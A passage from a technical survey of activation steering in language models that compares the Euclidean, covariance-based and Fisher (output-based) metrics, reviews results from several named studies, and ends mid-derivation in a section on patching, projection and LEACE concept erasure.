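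Under some conditions, the choice between M = I and M = Σ⁻¹ makes no difference. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the density of activations is constant on ellipsoids around the mean, and that the two classes are separated by a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the ellipsoids' axes. It proves that Δ is then perpendicular to the boundary, so moving along Δ is the shortest way across in Euclidean distance.

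The argument depends mainly on the assumption about the axis. Pham and colleagues prove that Δ and the LDA direction coincide exactly when Δ is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance. If the boundary is tilted relative to the axes, Δ still points along Σq for data of this shape, so it is still the shortest way across the boundary in Mahalanobis distance, but no longer in Euclidean distance.

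### Tests of covariance-based steering

Sadeghi and Becker's experiment comes closest to a controlled test of the two metrics. Their best probes have weights (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δ. Adding these weights directly is the conversion with M = I, and adding Δ is the covariance-based conversion, with M = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹. Adding Δ steered clearly more than adding the weights for truthfulness, and about equally for sentiment.

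Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025, *In-Distribution Steering*) use Mahalanobis distance to choose the strength α of a push and keep Δ as its direction. They collect activations from prompts that already produce the desired behaviour, and find the distance from the mean within which 95% of them lie. At each token they then choose the largest α that keeps the steered activation within this distance. If no α does, they choose the one that brings the activation closest to the mean.

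The tests covered six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. When the models wrote free text, the method corrected 43–64% of the answers that lacked the desired behaviour, averaged over three datasets, while plain addition with α = 1 corrected 26–41%. But on refusal, plain addition did better in three of the six models and produced text with lower perplexity in all six.

The overall gain is hard to attribute to the Mahalanobis distance. On Gemma-2-2B, where Vogels and colleagues report the coefficients, their method used 1.5 to 4 times the average coefficient of plain addition, and they tried only two fixed strengths. Their ablations vary the distance threshold and other settings, but don't replace the Mahalanobis distance with a Euclidean one.

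They also measure distance only within the leading principal components, which account for 40% of the variance, because covariance estimates are unreliable in high dimensions. This leaves out the low-variance directions, where Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive. In the two-dimensional example, this would mean ignoring the first coordinate, which contributes nearly all of the Euclidean push's Mahalanobis length.

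A small Mahalanobis norm also doesn't guarantee that a push changes only the intended concept. If most of the examples of a concept are about cooking, Δ will contain a cooking component. Activations vary a lot with topic, so a push along that component is small under Σ⁻¹. The steered model may then produce text about cooking even though its activations look normal.

Xenos and colleagues use covariance to remove such components. For each target concept, they look for directions along which its activations spread widely around the average of all the concept means, but other concepts' activations do not. They project the target's displacement from that average onto these directions and add the result.

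To test this, they built training sets for ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The unprojected vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The projected vector had a cosine of 0.07 and scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 they got by removing the known topic direction. In the main experiments, the method beat all six other steering methods on every combination of three models and four benchmarks. On AXBENCH it beat the ordinary difference in means by 75–151%, but prompting the model worked better still.

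This method uses the Euclidean inner product to project, to normalise and to set the strength of the steering vector. Its success is good evidence that covariance helps identify what to leave out of a steering vector, but it doesn't support using the inverse covariance to measure the size of a push.

### Matching the spread as well as the average

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) looked for the linear map plus a shift that moves one class of activations onto another with the least change. If only the class averages have to match, the best map adds the difference in means to every activation. They measured change by squared Euclidean distance, but the same map is best under any inner product M. The average squared length of the displacements is always at least the squared length of the average displacement, and the two are equal when every activation moves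 by the same vector.

They then require the covariances to match too. Let class 1 have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and let the target class have μ₂ and Σ₂. The map they derive sends h to μ₂ + W(h − μ₁), where

W = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2).

In one dimension, W is the ratio of the target class's standard deviation to the source class's. If the source class has a standard deviation of 1 and the target class has 2, the map doubles each activation's distance from the source mean and then shifts the result. If the covariances are equal, W = I and only the shift remains.

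The inner product does matter here, because many matrices turn Σ₁ into Σ₂. We can whiten the first class, rotate it in any way, and then give it the second class's covariance. Singh and colleagues use the covariances to set the target and Euclidean distance to choose among these matrices, taking the one that moves the activations least. A different M would generally select another matrix.

They tested both maps on final-layer activations. In one task, a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies, and the researchers measured how much its accuracy on each profession differed between men and women. In another, they steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text.

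| | No steering | Matching means | Matching means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Gender gap, Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Toxicity probability | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Perplexity of generated text | 24.7 | 28.0 | 30.7 |

Matching the covariances reduced the gender gap in every model and lowered the classifier's accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. The toxicity result is harder to interpret because perplexity rose as toxicity fell. A larger shift without covariance matching might have produced the same trade-off. Both maps worked about equally well in a further test on bias between dialects of English.

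### Keeping the norm fixed

Adding a steering vector to an activation changes both the activation's direction and its length. Some researchers prefer to rotate the activation towards the steering vector and keep its length the same, because they think concepts are encoded in direction alone. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this idea on seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets that cover truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment.

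Probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 did about as well as probes trained on the original activations, while probes trained only on the length did little better than chance. The probed concepts are therefore encoded mainly in direction, as one might expect in models whose layers normalise their inputs.

They then compared six ways of steering with the same difference in means:

- adding a fixed multiple of the vector
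- doing the same and then restoring the original length
- adding a different multiple at each token, so that the cosine between the activation and the vector reaches a chosen target
- rotating each activation to that target cosine, with its length fixed
- rotating each activation by a fixed angle, with its length fixed
- rotating to the target cosine and then multiplying the length by a constant between 0.9 and 1.2

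Rotating an activation to a high target cosine while keeping its length fixed could greatly increase perplexity on ordinary text and lower scores on a general knowledge test. Adding enough of the steering vector to reach the same cosine often did much less damage. At a target of 0.7, making the rotated activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed performance on the steered task by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

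Suppose an activation starts at right angles to the steering vector. Rotating it until its cosine with that vector is 0.7 shrinks the component along its original direction to 71% of its former length. Adding enough of the steering vector to reach the same cosine leaves that component unchanged but makes the activation 40% longer.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation can hold more information unrelated to the concept. But later layers rescale their inputs, so the length doesn't directly affect what they compute. In an RMSNorm model, making the residual stream 20% longer has the same effect as keeping its length and dividing everything later layers add to it by 1.2. The improvement may therefore come from weakening the later layers' response to an unusual activation.

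Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Restoring the activation's length after adding a fixed multiple of the steering vector made little difference, even though this also changes only the length. The experiments also steered each model at only one layer, three quarters of the way through.

Keeping the Euclidean norm fixed does not reliably keep an intervention safe. Reporting the norm is still useful, because a fixed α is a larger relative push for a short activation than for a long one. Activation lengths varied much more in Gemma than in the Llama and Qwen models.

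### Curved surfaces

The Euclidean product and the inverse covariance each use the same M to measure a push everywhere in the space. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue that this can't work for concepts whose activations lie on a curve or curved surface. The activations for days of the week, for example, form a loop. A straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the loop, where the model's activations don't normally lie.

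No fixed M can solve this problem, because the shortest path between two points is a straight line under every fixed inner product. Changing M can turn a circle into an ellipse, but a straight line between two points on the ellipse still passes through its interior. For the shortest path to follow the curve, M has to vary from point to point.

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve through the model's average output distributions. These also had a natural order, because when the model answers "Friday" it puts most of the remaining probability on nearby days.

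Next, they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. At each step they measured how far the output distribution was from the curve of natural outputs, and added up these distances over the path. The table also gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight | Total deviation, along the curve | Total deviation, straight |
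|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved smoothly from one day to the next along the curve, but it jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight path. In some tasks, the straight path also made unrelated tokens more likely than any of the answers.

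The researchers also started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring these to stay near the activation curve. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This is stronger evidence than the smooth transitions alone, because the search used the model's outputs to choose the path. However, the search was limited to 32 principal components of the activations, so it could not have found paths outside them.

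Similar results held for a two-dimensional grid that the model learned from its prompt, and for a small video model of a car in a valley. Steering the car's position in a straight line made the video model draw the car blurred or in an ambiguous place at intermediate steps.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe steering along the activation curve with a metric that is a multiple of the identity at each point, small where activations are common and large where they are rare. At any single point, this metric gives the same angles as the dot product, so for a very small push the least-cost formula gives the same direction as it does with M = I. The metric makes a difference only over longer distances, where the least-cost path detours through regions where activations are common. They also propose a metric based on the model's outputs, which can change the direction of even a small push.

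### When a straight line is enough

The straight and curved paths in these experiments had the same endpoints, so both methods end with the same activation when the aim is only to change the answer from Monday to Thursday. The choice of path matters when someone wants to stop at an intermediate point, for example to produce a moderate amount of a trait.

The curvature also matters less for short moves. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line between neighbouring days would be only 0.10 from the circle. For days three steps apart, it would be 0.78 away.

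Fitting a curve also requires knowing the order of the values in advance, and it is unclear what the order would be for refusal or sycophancy. Wurgaft and colleagues list such concepts as untested, along with effects on whole passages of text rather than on the next token.

For concepts of this kind, adding a single vector has done well against more elaborate methods. In all 12 combinations, Xenos and colleagues' method outperformed others, including one that rotates activations and one that applies a separate fitted map to each coordinate.

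Better data can also improve straight-line steering without changing the geometry. Bodin and colleagues computed a refusal vector from each of seven safety datasets, using 256 examples per dataset and giving every vector the same Euclidean length. They counted a prompt as steerable if at least one strength switched the response between refusing and complying. On the chat model Tülu-3-8B, the share of steerable prompts ranged from 73% to 99% depending on the dataset.

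## Steering with a metric taken from the model's output

A steering push can be short, or typical of the data, and still change predictions unrelated to the intended concept. The Fisher metric captures this side effect directly because it measures a push by how far it moves the model's next-token probabilities. Among pushes that change the concept by a given amount, the shortest under this metric is the one that changes the predictions least.

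### Deriving the metric

The usual measure of the change from probabilities p to new probabilities p′ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all tokens y of p(y) log(p(y)/p′(y)). It is zero when p and p′ are the same and positive otherwise.

At the final layer, the log-probability of token y is gᵀh − A(h), where A(h) is the logarithm of the softmax total. If we add a push δ to h, the definition of KL divergence becomes

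KL = A(h + δ) − A(h) − ḡᵀδ,

where ḡ is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the current probabilities. The gradient of A is also ḡ, so the terms proportional to δ cancel. For a small push, this leaves

KL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, with H = Σ p(y)(g_y − ḡ)(g_y − ḡ)ᵀ.

H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors when we draw tokens with their current probabilities. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that δᵀHδ is the variance, under those probabilities, of the logit changes that a push δ causes. If δ raises every logit equally, this variance is zero and the softmax probabilities don't change.

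Chentsov's theorem, which Picozzi (2026) cites in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, provides another, more general argument for this choice. The theorem establishes that only one metric on probability distributions, up to scale, is unchanged by transformations that preserve statistical information. Mabrok (2026) derives H in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* by translating that metric into the activation's coordinates.

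### A different covariance for each context

H equals the vocabulary-wide covariance used to define the causal inner product only when all tokens are equally likely. Otherwise, H depends on the context, and very unlikely tokens hardly affect it.

Suppose a vocabulary has three words, "father" at (0, 0), "mother" at (1, 0) and "friend" at (2, 1), and the model gives them probabilities of 72%, 8% and 20%. We want to make "mother" as likely as "father" without affecting "friend". The readout vector for the log-odds of "mother" over "father" is (1, 0), and every push in the table raises these log-odds by 2.20.

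| Method | Push | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Euclidean | (2.20, 0) | 4% | 4% | 92% |
| Covariance of the vocabulary | (2.20, −3.30) | 35% | 35% | 29% |
| H at the starting point | (2.20, −4.17) | 43% | 43% | 15% |
| H recomputed after each small step | (2.20, −3.81) | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The Euclidean push raises the logit of "friend" twice as much as that of "mother", so "friend" becomes the more likely word. Both covariance methods correct most of this error, but only the method that recomputes H leaves "friend" at 20%. The best direction changes during the push, from (1, −1.9) to (1, −1.5).

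### Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

Most steering takes place at a middle layer, where the later layers transform a push before it reaches the output. Let J be the Jacobian of those layers, the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the middle one. A small push δ moves the final activation by about Jδ, so

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

G is called the pullback of H. Similarly, a probe w on the final activation pulls back to q = Jᵀw at the middle layer.

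Picozzi checked this approximation with small pushes at three depths in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22.

G also transforms correctly when the coordinates change. If h becomes Ah and the later layers are adjusted to compensate, J becomes JA⁻¹ and G becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹, as a metric should. The smallest push under G, along G⁻¹q, is therefore the same intervention in any coordinates. Changing the coordinates of the final activation does not affect G, because the changes to J and H cancel.

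In practice, G has no usable inverse, because many directions barely affect the next token. Researchers therefore add a multiple of the identity and compute (G + αI)⁻¹q, which reintroduces the Euclidean inner product. When Picozzi tested this under a change of coordinates, transforming the added term along with G reproduced the original direction almost exactly, but using αI again in the new coordinates changed the direction substantially.

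This matters less in the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer, because the rotations and reflections allowed there leave the identity matrix unchanged. Wang and colleagues set α to the median positive eigenvalue of G to account for the overall scale. However, half of the positive eigenvalues are then no larger than α, so the Euclidean term has at least as much influence as G in those directions.

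### Dual steering

Park and colleagues (2026) developed a steering method for the final layer based on this geometry. They describe each prediction with two sets of coordinates: the primal coordinates are the activation h, and the dual coordinates are the average unembedding vector ḡ = φ(h). If every nonzero change to h changes at least one probability, h and ḡ determine each other.

Moving in a straight line has different effects in the two sets of coordinates. At the midpoint between two activations (the primal midpoint), the model favours tokens that are likely in both contexts, while at the midpoint between their dual coordinates it gives weight to tokens that are likely in either. Park and colleagues compare the first to AND and the second to OR. In MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images, the primal midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" strongly favoured a picture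 of a black-and-white dog.

The dual coordinates are an average of unembedding vectors, which are readout vectors like the probe w, so Park and colleagues add the probe there instead of to the activation:

φ(h′) = φ(h) + tw.

In the three-word example, φ starts at (0.48, 0.2) and ends at (0.80, 0.2). Its second coordinate is the probability of "friend", which stays fixed because the probe is (1, 0).

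Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, dual steering produces the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction. Changes to h′ that preserve its score have zero dot product with w. At the minimum, no such change can reduce the divergence, so the gradient of the divergence with respect to h′, which is φ(h′) − φ(h), must be a multiple of w.

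The theorem on off-target change needs two more assumptions:

- The probe score fully determines the probability of the concept.
- The prediction separates into a concept part and an off-target part. For example, the split between masculine and feminine words must be the same for "father"/"mother" as for "uncle"/"aunt". The off-target part consists of the total probability of each pair and the probability of every token outside the pairs.

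The KL divergence is then the sum of two terms. The first is the change in the concept, multiplied by the original total probability of all the pairs, and the second is the off-target change. The target score fixes the first term, so minimizing the sum also minimizes the off-target change.

Following the dual path exactly is often impossible. Every prediction's dual coordinates lie inside the convex hull of the unembedding vectors, and a large step can leave it. Also, if nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", H contains almost no variation between masculine and feminine words, so Hv = w has no usable solution. The algorithm instead repeats these steps:

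1. Compute H from the current prediction.
2. Solve (H + αI)v = w, with α = 0.005.
3. Move the activation a small fixed distance along v.

When H lacks the concept's direction, the αI term first raises the prediction's entropy, spreading probability over more tokens. Once the alternative tokens have some probability, the path follows the intended direction more closely.

### Results on Gemma and MetaCLIP

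The language experiments used Gemma-3-4B and four concepts: three verb forms and the change from English to French. Park and colleagues chose web-text contexts in which the three most likely tokens all belonged to the concept's word pairs and had a combined probability of at least 70%. The MetaCLIP-2 experiments used a collection of images as the vocabulary, and the concepts included changing dogs to cats and blue shapes to red ones.

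At equal concept probability, dual steering generally kept more probability on the word pairs than Euclidean steering, which adds the same vector to the activation. It also generally changed the off-target distribution less, as measured by KL divergence, and better preserved the ranking of off-target tokens. In one context ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering moved much of it to "to". With the caption "a photo of one cat", Euclidean steering towards "dog" passed through a stage where the top image showed a cat and a dog together.

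The assumption about the probe didn't hold exactly. At a given probe score, steered activations usually had a lower concept probability than natural ones, so the score overstated how far the concept had changed. The comparison is still fair in this respect because it matched the methods on concept probability, not probe score.

### When adding the vector works as well

Park and colleagues explain why Euclidean steering sometimes preserved the off-target distribution well. Adding a vector to the activation solves a mirror-image problem, that of minimizing the KL divergence from the new prediction to the old one. In this version, the change in the concept is multiplied by the new total probability of the word pairs, so steering can reduce the divergence by moving probability away from the pairs, as in the example where it moved to "friend". If the total stays constant, this can't happen, and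 Euclidean steering also minimizes the off-target change.

The total tends to stay constant when the pairs start with nearly all the probability and the vector raises the logits of their words more than those of other tokens. In the example, the vector raises the logit of "friend" more than that of either word in the pair.

The results also depend on the choice of vector. Park and colleagues tried the ordinary difference in means Δ and the difference between average dual coordinates. Adding Δ to the activation kept the total roughly constant for several concepts and did well on off-target KL divergence, but dual steering preserved rankings better.

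This makes sense because Δ is already a vector to add, while the difference between average dual coordinates is a readout vector. The clearest failures of Euclidean steering came from adding that readout vector to activations. The case for dual steering is therefore stronger when the alternative is adding probe weights than when it is adding Δ, the most common method.

### Changing only the metric at middle layers

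*FishBack*, the method by Wang and colleagues, uses the pullback metric G at middle layers. They first measured how far G is from the Euclidean metric. In GPT-2 Small, the difference between G and even the closest multiple of the identity had a Frobenius norm (the square root of the summed squared entries) more than 97% as large as G's. G's effective rank was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions.

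These figures show that Euclidean length is a poor predictor of the effect on the output. They don't show how much steering would improve, because that also depends on q's orientation relative to G's axes.

The most informative experiment replaced G with the identity, giving a Euclidean version of the method, and kept everything else the same. It covered three verb-form concepts, such as "run" to "runs", and steered each context until the target forms had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the concept's probability. The table gives the Euclidean version's off-target KL divergence divided by *FishBack*'s, for cases where both reached the target.

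| Model and layers | Median ratio | Middle half of cases | *FishBack* lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layers 3–11 | 1.30 | 1.03–1.82 | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | 1.79 | 0.90–5.13 | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 | 2.45 | 1.38–4.84 | 87% |

In the two larger models, there was no significant gain at the deepest layers tested, about three quarters of the way through. The ratio between G's largest and smallest measured eigenvalues was lower there than at early layers, which limits how much a different metric can help.

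The Qwen result covers an unusual subset of cases. The Euclidean version reached 23–36% of the targets at the two layers in the table, compared with 68–75% for *FishBack*. Wang and colleagues say this is because the Euclidean version's steps advanced the concept too slowly.

*FishBack* also modifies the least-cost push before applying it. It fixes the cosine between the push and q at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the larger models, and uses G only to choose the rest of the direction. In the larger models, the computed least-cost direction had a median cosine with q of 0.68 to 0.87, so the applied push turned further from q than the least-cost direction did. The ablation therefore tests a correction that is based on G but whose strength was set by hand.

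Another test used H at the middle layers without the Jacobian. In the larger models, this gave nearly the same directions as Euclidean steering and no measurable benefit. In GPT-2 Small, it did worse than Euclidean steering at three of the four layers. H, the metric for the output layer, is therefore not a substitute for G earlier in the model.

### Comparisons with other steering methods

Wang and colleagues also compared *FishBack* with five existing methods. The numbers are again median ratios of off-target KL divergence, so values above 1 mean *FishBack* did better.

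| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (contrastive activation addition) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between two prompts (ActAdd) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Probes on attention heads (ITI) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Learned intervention (ReFT) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Matching means and covariances (*Representation Surgery*) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
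| Best of the five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

These ratios reflect other differences as well as the effect of the metric. *FishBack* computes a new direction for each context and updates it along the way, while the difference in means uses one vector for every context. On GPT-2 Small, that single vector was nearly as good as the Euclidean version of *FishBack* (1.42 compared with 1.30), although the ratios come from somewhat different cases.

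The scores also leave out an important side effect, the movement of probability between the concept's pairs and other tokens. To measure off-target change, Wang and colleagues removed the words in the pairs and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the three-word example, the Euclidean push would get a perfect score even though it raises the probability of "friend" from 20% to 92%, because "friend" is the only token outside the pair.

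Wang and colleagues justify the measure by saying the concept's words have only a small share of the probability. But in the contexts they selected, the three most likely tokens were all such words and together had at least 70% of it. The measure therefore covers at most 30% of the original probability. Park and colleagues' measure includes the total probability of each pair, so it would detect the change in the example.

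### How much the gain depends on the size of the step

Picozzi reports much larger gains. In one experiment, Picozzi recomputed the Fisher and Euclidean directions after every small step and added up the KL divergence along each path. For the same change in the objective, the Euclidean paths accumulated 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as the Fisher paths. This total includes the intended change and every small movement on the way, so it isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' off-target scores at the endpoint.

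Before each intervention, Picozzi also used G to predict the size of the gain by calculating how much more KL divergence the Euclidean push would cause than the Fisher push. Over 3,515 measurements in 11 models, the median ratio of the measured gain to the predicted one was 0.97. The ratio fell as the pushes grew, averaging 0.92, 0.86 and 0.76 for the three sizes tested. The gain was largest at early and middle layers and shrank towards the output, which agrees with the results on the two 8-billion-parameter models.

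Picozzi also tested whether one push could work for many prompts, by computing a push from four prompts in each of four models and applying it to eight others. The metric was G averaged over four reference prompts, on which the model's behaviour was supposed to stay the same. The push raised the average preference for true or non-sycophantic answers in all 24 settings. It also changed predictions on continuations of the reference prompts about 3 to 6 times less than a Euclidean push did. However, the metric came from these same reference prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the push preserves behaviour on other prompts.

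### Longer outputs and behaviours

H and G measure the effect of steering on one next-token distribution. In a long answer, each changed token also alters the input for later tokens, and steering at a middle layer can affect later positions through attention.

Entesari and colleagues address the first of these problems. Their method adds a separate vector u to the final activation at each position and searches for vectors that raise a reward, such as the score from a model of human preferences. It subtracts a penalty of ½uᵀF̄u from the reward for each vector, where F̄ is H averaged over texts the model generates without steering. They prove that, for small vectors and texts of fixed length, the gradient of the total penalty matches that of the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered distributions over whole texts, up to an error of second order in the size of the vectors.

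They tested four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters on open-ended questions and programming problems, with answers of up to 512 tokens. When every method used the same number of samples, theirs had the highest average reward in five of seven combinations of model and task. In a sixth, it tied with choosing the best of many unsteered answers.

A smaller experiment on 100 questions compared different penalties in a model with 1.2 billion parameters:

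| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Euclidean length of the pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 | 340 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 | 475 |
| KL penalty estimated directly | 8.49 | 120.1 | 459 |
| Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 0.9 | 48 |
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | not applicable | not applicable |

The Fisher penalty reduced the KL divergence by 71% compared with no penalty, without lowering the reward. The table doesn't show that the Fisher penalty is better than a Euclidean penalty, because the Euclidean penalty was so strong that it nearly stopped the steering. A fair comparison would vary the strength of both penalties and compare rewards at equal KL divergence. The same preference model both guided the search and scored the answers, so a higher reward could partly reflect flaws in that model.

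The evidence on honesty is more limited. Wang and colleagues tested only verb forms. Picozzi tested instruction-tuned models on preferences between true and false statements about capital cities, resistance to sycophancy, and writing style. For the same average change in the objective, steering with the output-based metric produced 30 to 190 times less off-target divergence than Euclidean steering for capital cities and 8 to 74 times less for sycophancy. These experiments measured changes in the model's probabilities, so it is unclear whether its written answers became more honest.

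### What KL divergence leaves out

Using KL divergence to judge a method that minimizes KL divergence is partly circular. If a small Fisher push and a small Euclidean push have the same effect on the concept, the Fisher push can't cause more total divergence, up to approximation error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the theory. Their experiments are still useful because they use larger pushes and score only part of the prediction, conditions under which the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain. Rankings and rewards are more independent checks, and tests of factual knowledge or refusal after steering would be better still.

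KL divergence also gives little weight to rare tokens, even when they matter for safety. Raising the probability of a dangerous token from 0.001% to 0.1% gives a KL divergence of about 0.0009, which is close to the 0.0008 from moving a choice between two harmless words from 50–50 to 52–48. A push that is small under the Fisher metric can therefore make a rare harmful output 100 times more likely.

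Researchers could reduce this risk by adding the harmful outputs to the constraints or by averaging G over prompts where such outputs are more likely, but both methods require knowing in advance which outputs to guard against.

The computation required also limits everyday use. In an 8-billion-parameter model, *FishBack* needs the equivalent of about 280 partial forward passes to analyze each context, plus about two for each of 30 steering steps. Adding a fixed vector takes almost no computation. Picozzi's reusable pushes avoid most of the extra computation when the model is running, but they don't adapt to each context as recomputing the metric does. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) reduces computation by keeping an ordinary steering vector and using a bound on the KL divergence only to set the vector's length.

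## Erasing, ablating and patching part of an activation

Steering adds a vector to an activation, whereas patching and ablation replace or remove all or part of one to find out what the model uses it for. Replacing a whole activation requires no inner product, but replacing or removing only part of it does, because researchers have to decide what counts as the rest.

### Replacing the whole activation

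*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the basic patching procedure. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps recall where landmarks are. Copying the whole activation has the same effect in any coordinate system.

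Attribution patching is a faster approximation that avoids a separate run for every component. Let a be the stored activation, b the one it would replace, and g the gradient at b of a score such as the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The estimated effect of the patch is gᵀ(a − b). This estimate is the same in any coordinates because it pairs a readout vector with a difference between activations, even though the formula looks like a Euclidean inner product. It can still be inaccurate if the score responds non-linearly to the patch.

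### Orthogonal and oblique projection

Suppose we want to remove only the part of h that lies along a direction v. The direction alone doesn't tell us how much of h that is, just as a point's coordinate along one axis depends on where the other axes point. We also need a readout vector w, scaled so that wᵀv = 1. The edit is then

h → h − (wᵀh)v.

The "rest" consists of all activations with wᵀh = 0, which the edit doesn't change. To patch along v from activation a into activation b, we add wᵀ(a − b)v to b.

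An orthogonal projection sets w proportional to v, so the rest is the part of the activation at right angles to v under the dot product. Any other w gives an oblique projection. This projection is orthogonal under some other inner product M, with w proportional to Mv.

If a later layer computes uᵀh from the activation h, the edit changes the result by −(wᵀh)(uᵀv). The result stays the same for every h only when uᵀv = 0, whatever w is. Otherwise, w determines which inputs the edit affects and by how much.

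Orthogonal projection is the usual choice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removes k directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning by replacing h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are orthonormal. It describes the other 5,120 − k coordinates as untouched. This is true of coordinates at right angles to the subspace, but the values read by layers whose readout vectors overlap with the subspace will change.

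*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) also uses orthogonal projection, in one case to remove the directions of a sparse autoencoder's encoder weights from the activation. These weights are readout vectors, so the edit sets some scores to zero. Setting a single score qᵀh to zero is a steering problem with a target change of −qᵀh. The smallest edit that achieves this depends on the matrix M used to measure its size, and orthogonal projection is the solution when M = I.

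A single study can also use the same vector in both roles. Yao and colleagues point to a well-known paper on refusal that adds a difference-in-means vector to activations in one experiment and projects it out in another. Only the projection needs an inner product.

### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

Concept erasure tries to make a concept such as gender undetectable by linear probes. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. A matrix P therefore erases a binary concept if and only if PΔ = 0, where Δ is the difference between the two class means.

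This explains why an older method, iterative nullspace projection, removes so much. It trains a probe, projects out the probe's weights and repeats. But the weights usually don't point along Δ, so part of the class difference survives each round. Belrose and colleagues used both this method and theirs, LEACE, to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. Iterative nullspace projection had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier could still do better on what was left than always guessing the most common class.

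The condition PΔ = 0 leaves the choice of the rest open. LEACE chooses the P that changes the activations least on average, as measured by the mean of (Ph − h)ᵀM(Ph − h). Surprisingly, the same P is best for every inner product M. For a binary concept and activations with mean zero, it is

Ph = h − (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹h / ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) Δ.

LEACE reads the concept with the LDA probe and subtracts a multiple of the difference in means. This is the same as whitening the activations, projecting orthogonally and undoing the whitening.

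The best P does not depend on M because PΔ = 0 constrains each row of P separately, and each row determines one coordinate of the result. In coordinates where M is diagonal, M only sets the weight on each coordinate's error, and these weights don't matter when we can minimize each error separately. A steering target such as qᵀδ = ρ constrains all the coordinates together, so the best push does depend on M.

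Suppose the activations have covariance Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], and their covariance with the concept label is (1, 0).

| Edit | Result | Mean squared change | What remains of a class difference of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection, removing (1, 0) | (0, x₂) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (0.5x₂, x₂) | 0.75 | (0, 0) |
| Orthogonal projection, removing the LDA weights (1, −0.5) | (0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂) | 0.6 | (0.2, 0.4) |

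The orthogonal projection and LEACE both remove every linear trace of the concept. The projection deletes x₁, while LEACE replaces it with 0.5x₂, the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. Removing the probe's weights changes the activations least but doesn't erase the concept.

We can check that M makes no difference here. Every edit that erases the concept has the form (ax₂, bx₂). Let s = 0.5 − a and t = 1 − b. Since x₁ − 0.5x₂ is uncorrelated with x₂, the mean squared change under M is

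0.75M₁₁ + (M₁₁s² + 2M₁₂st + M₂₂t²).

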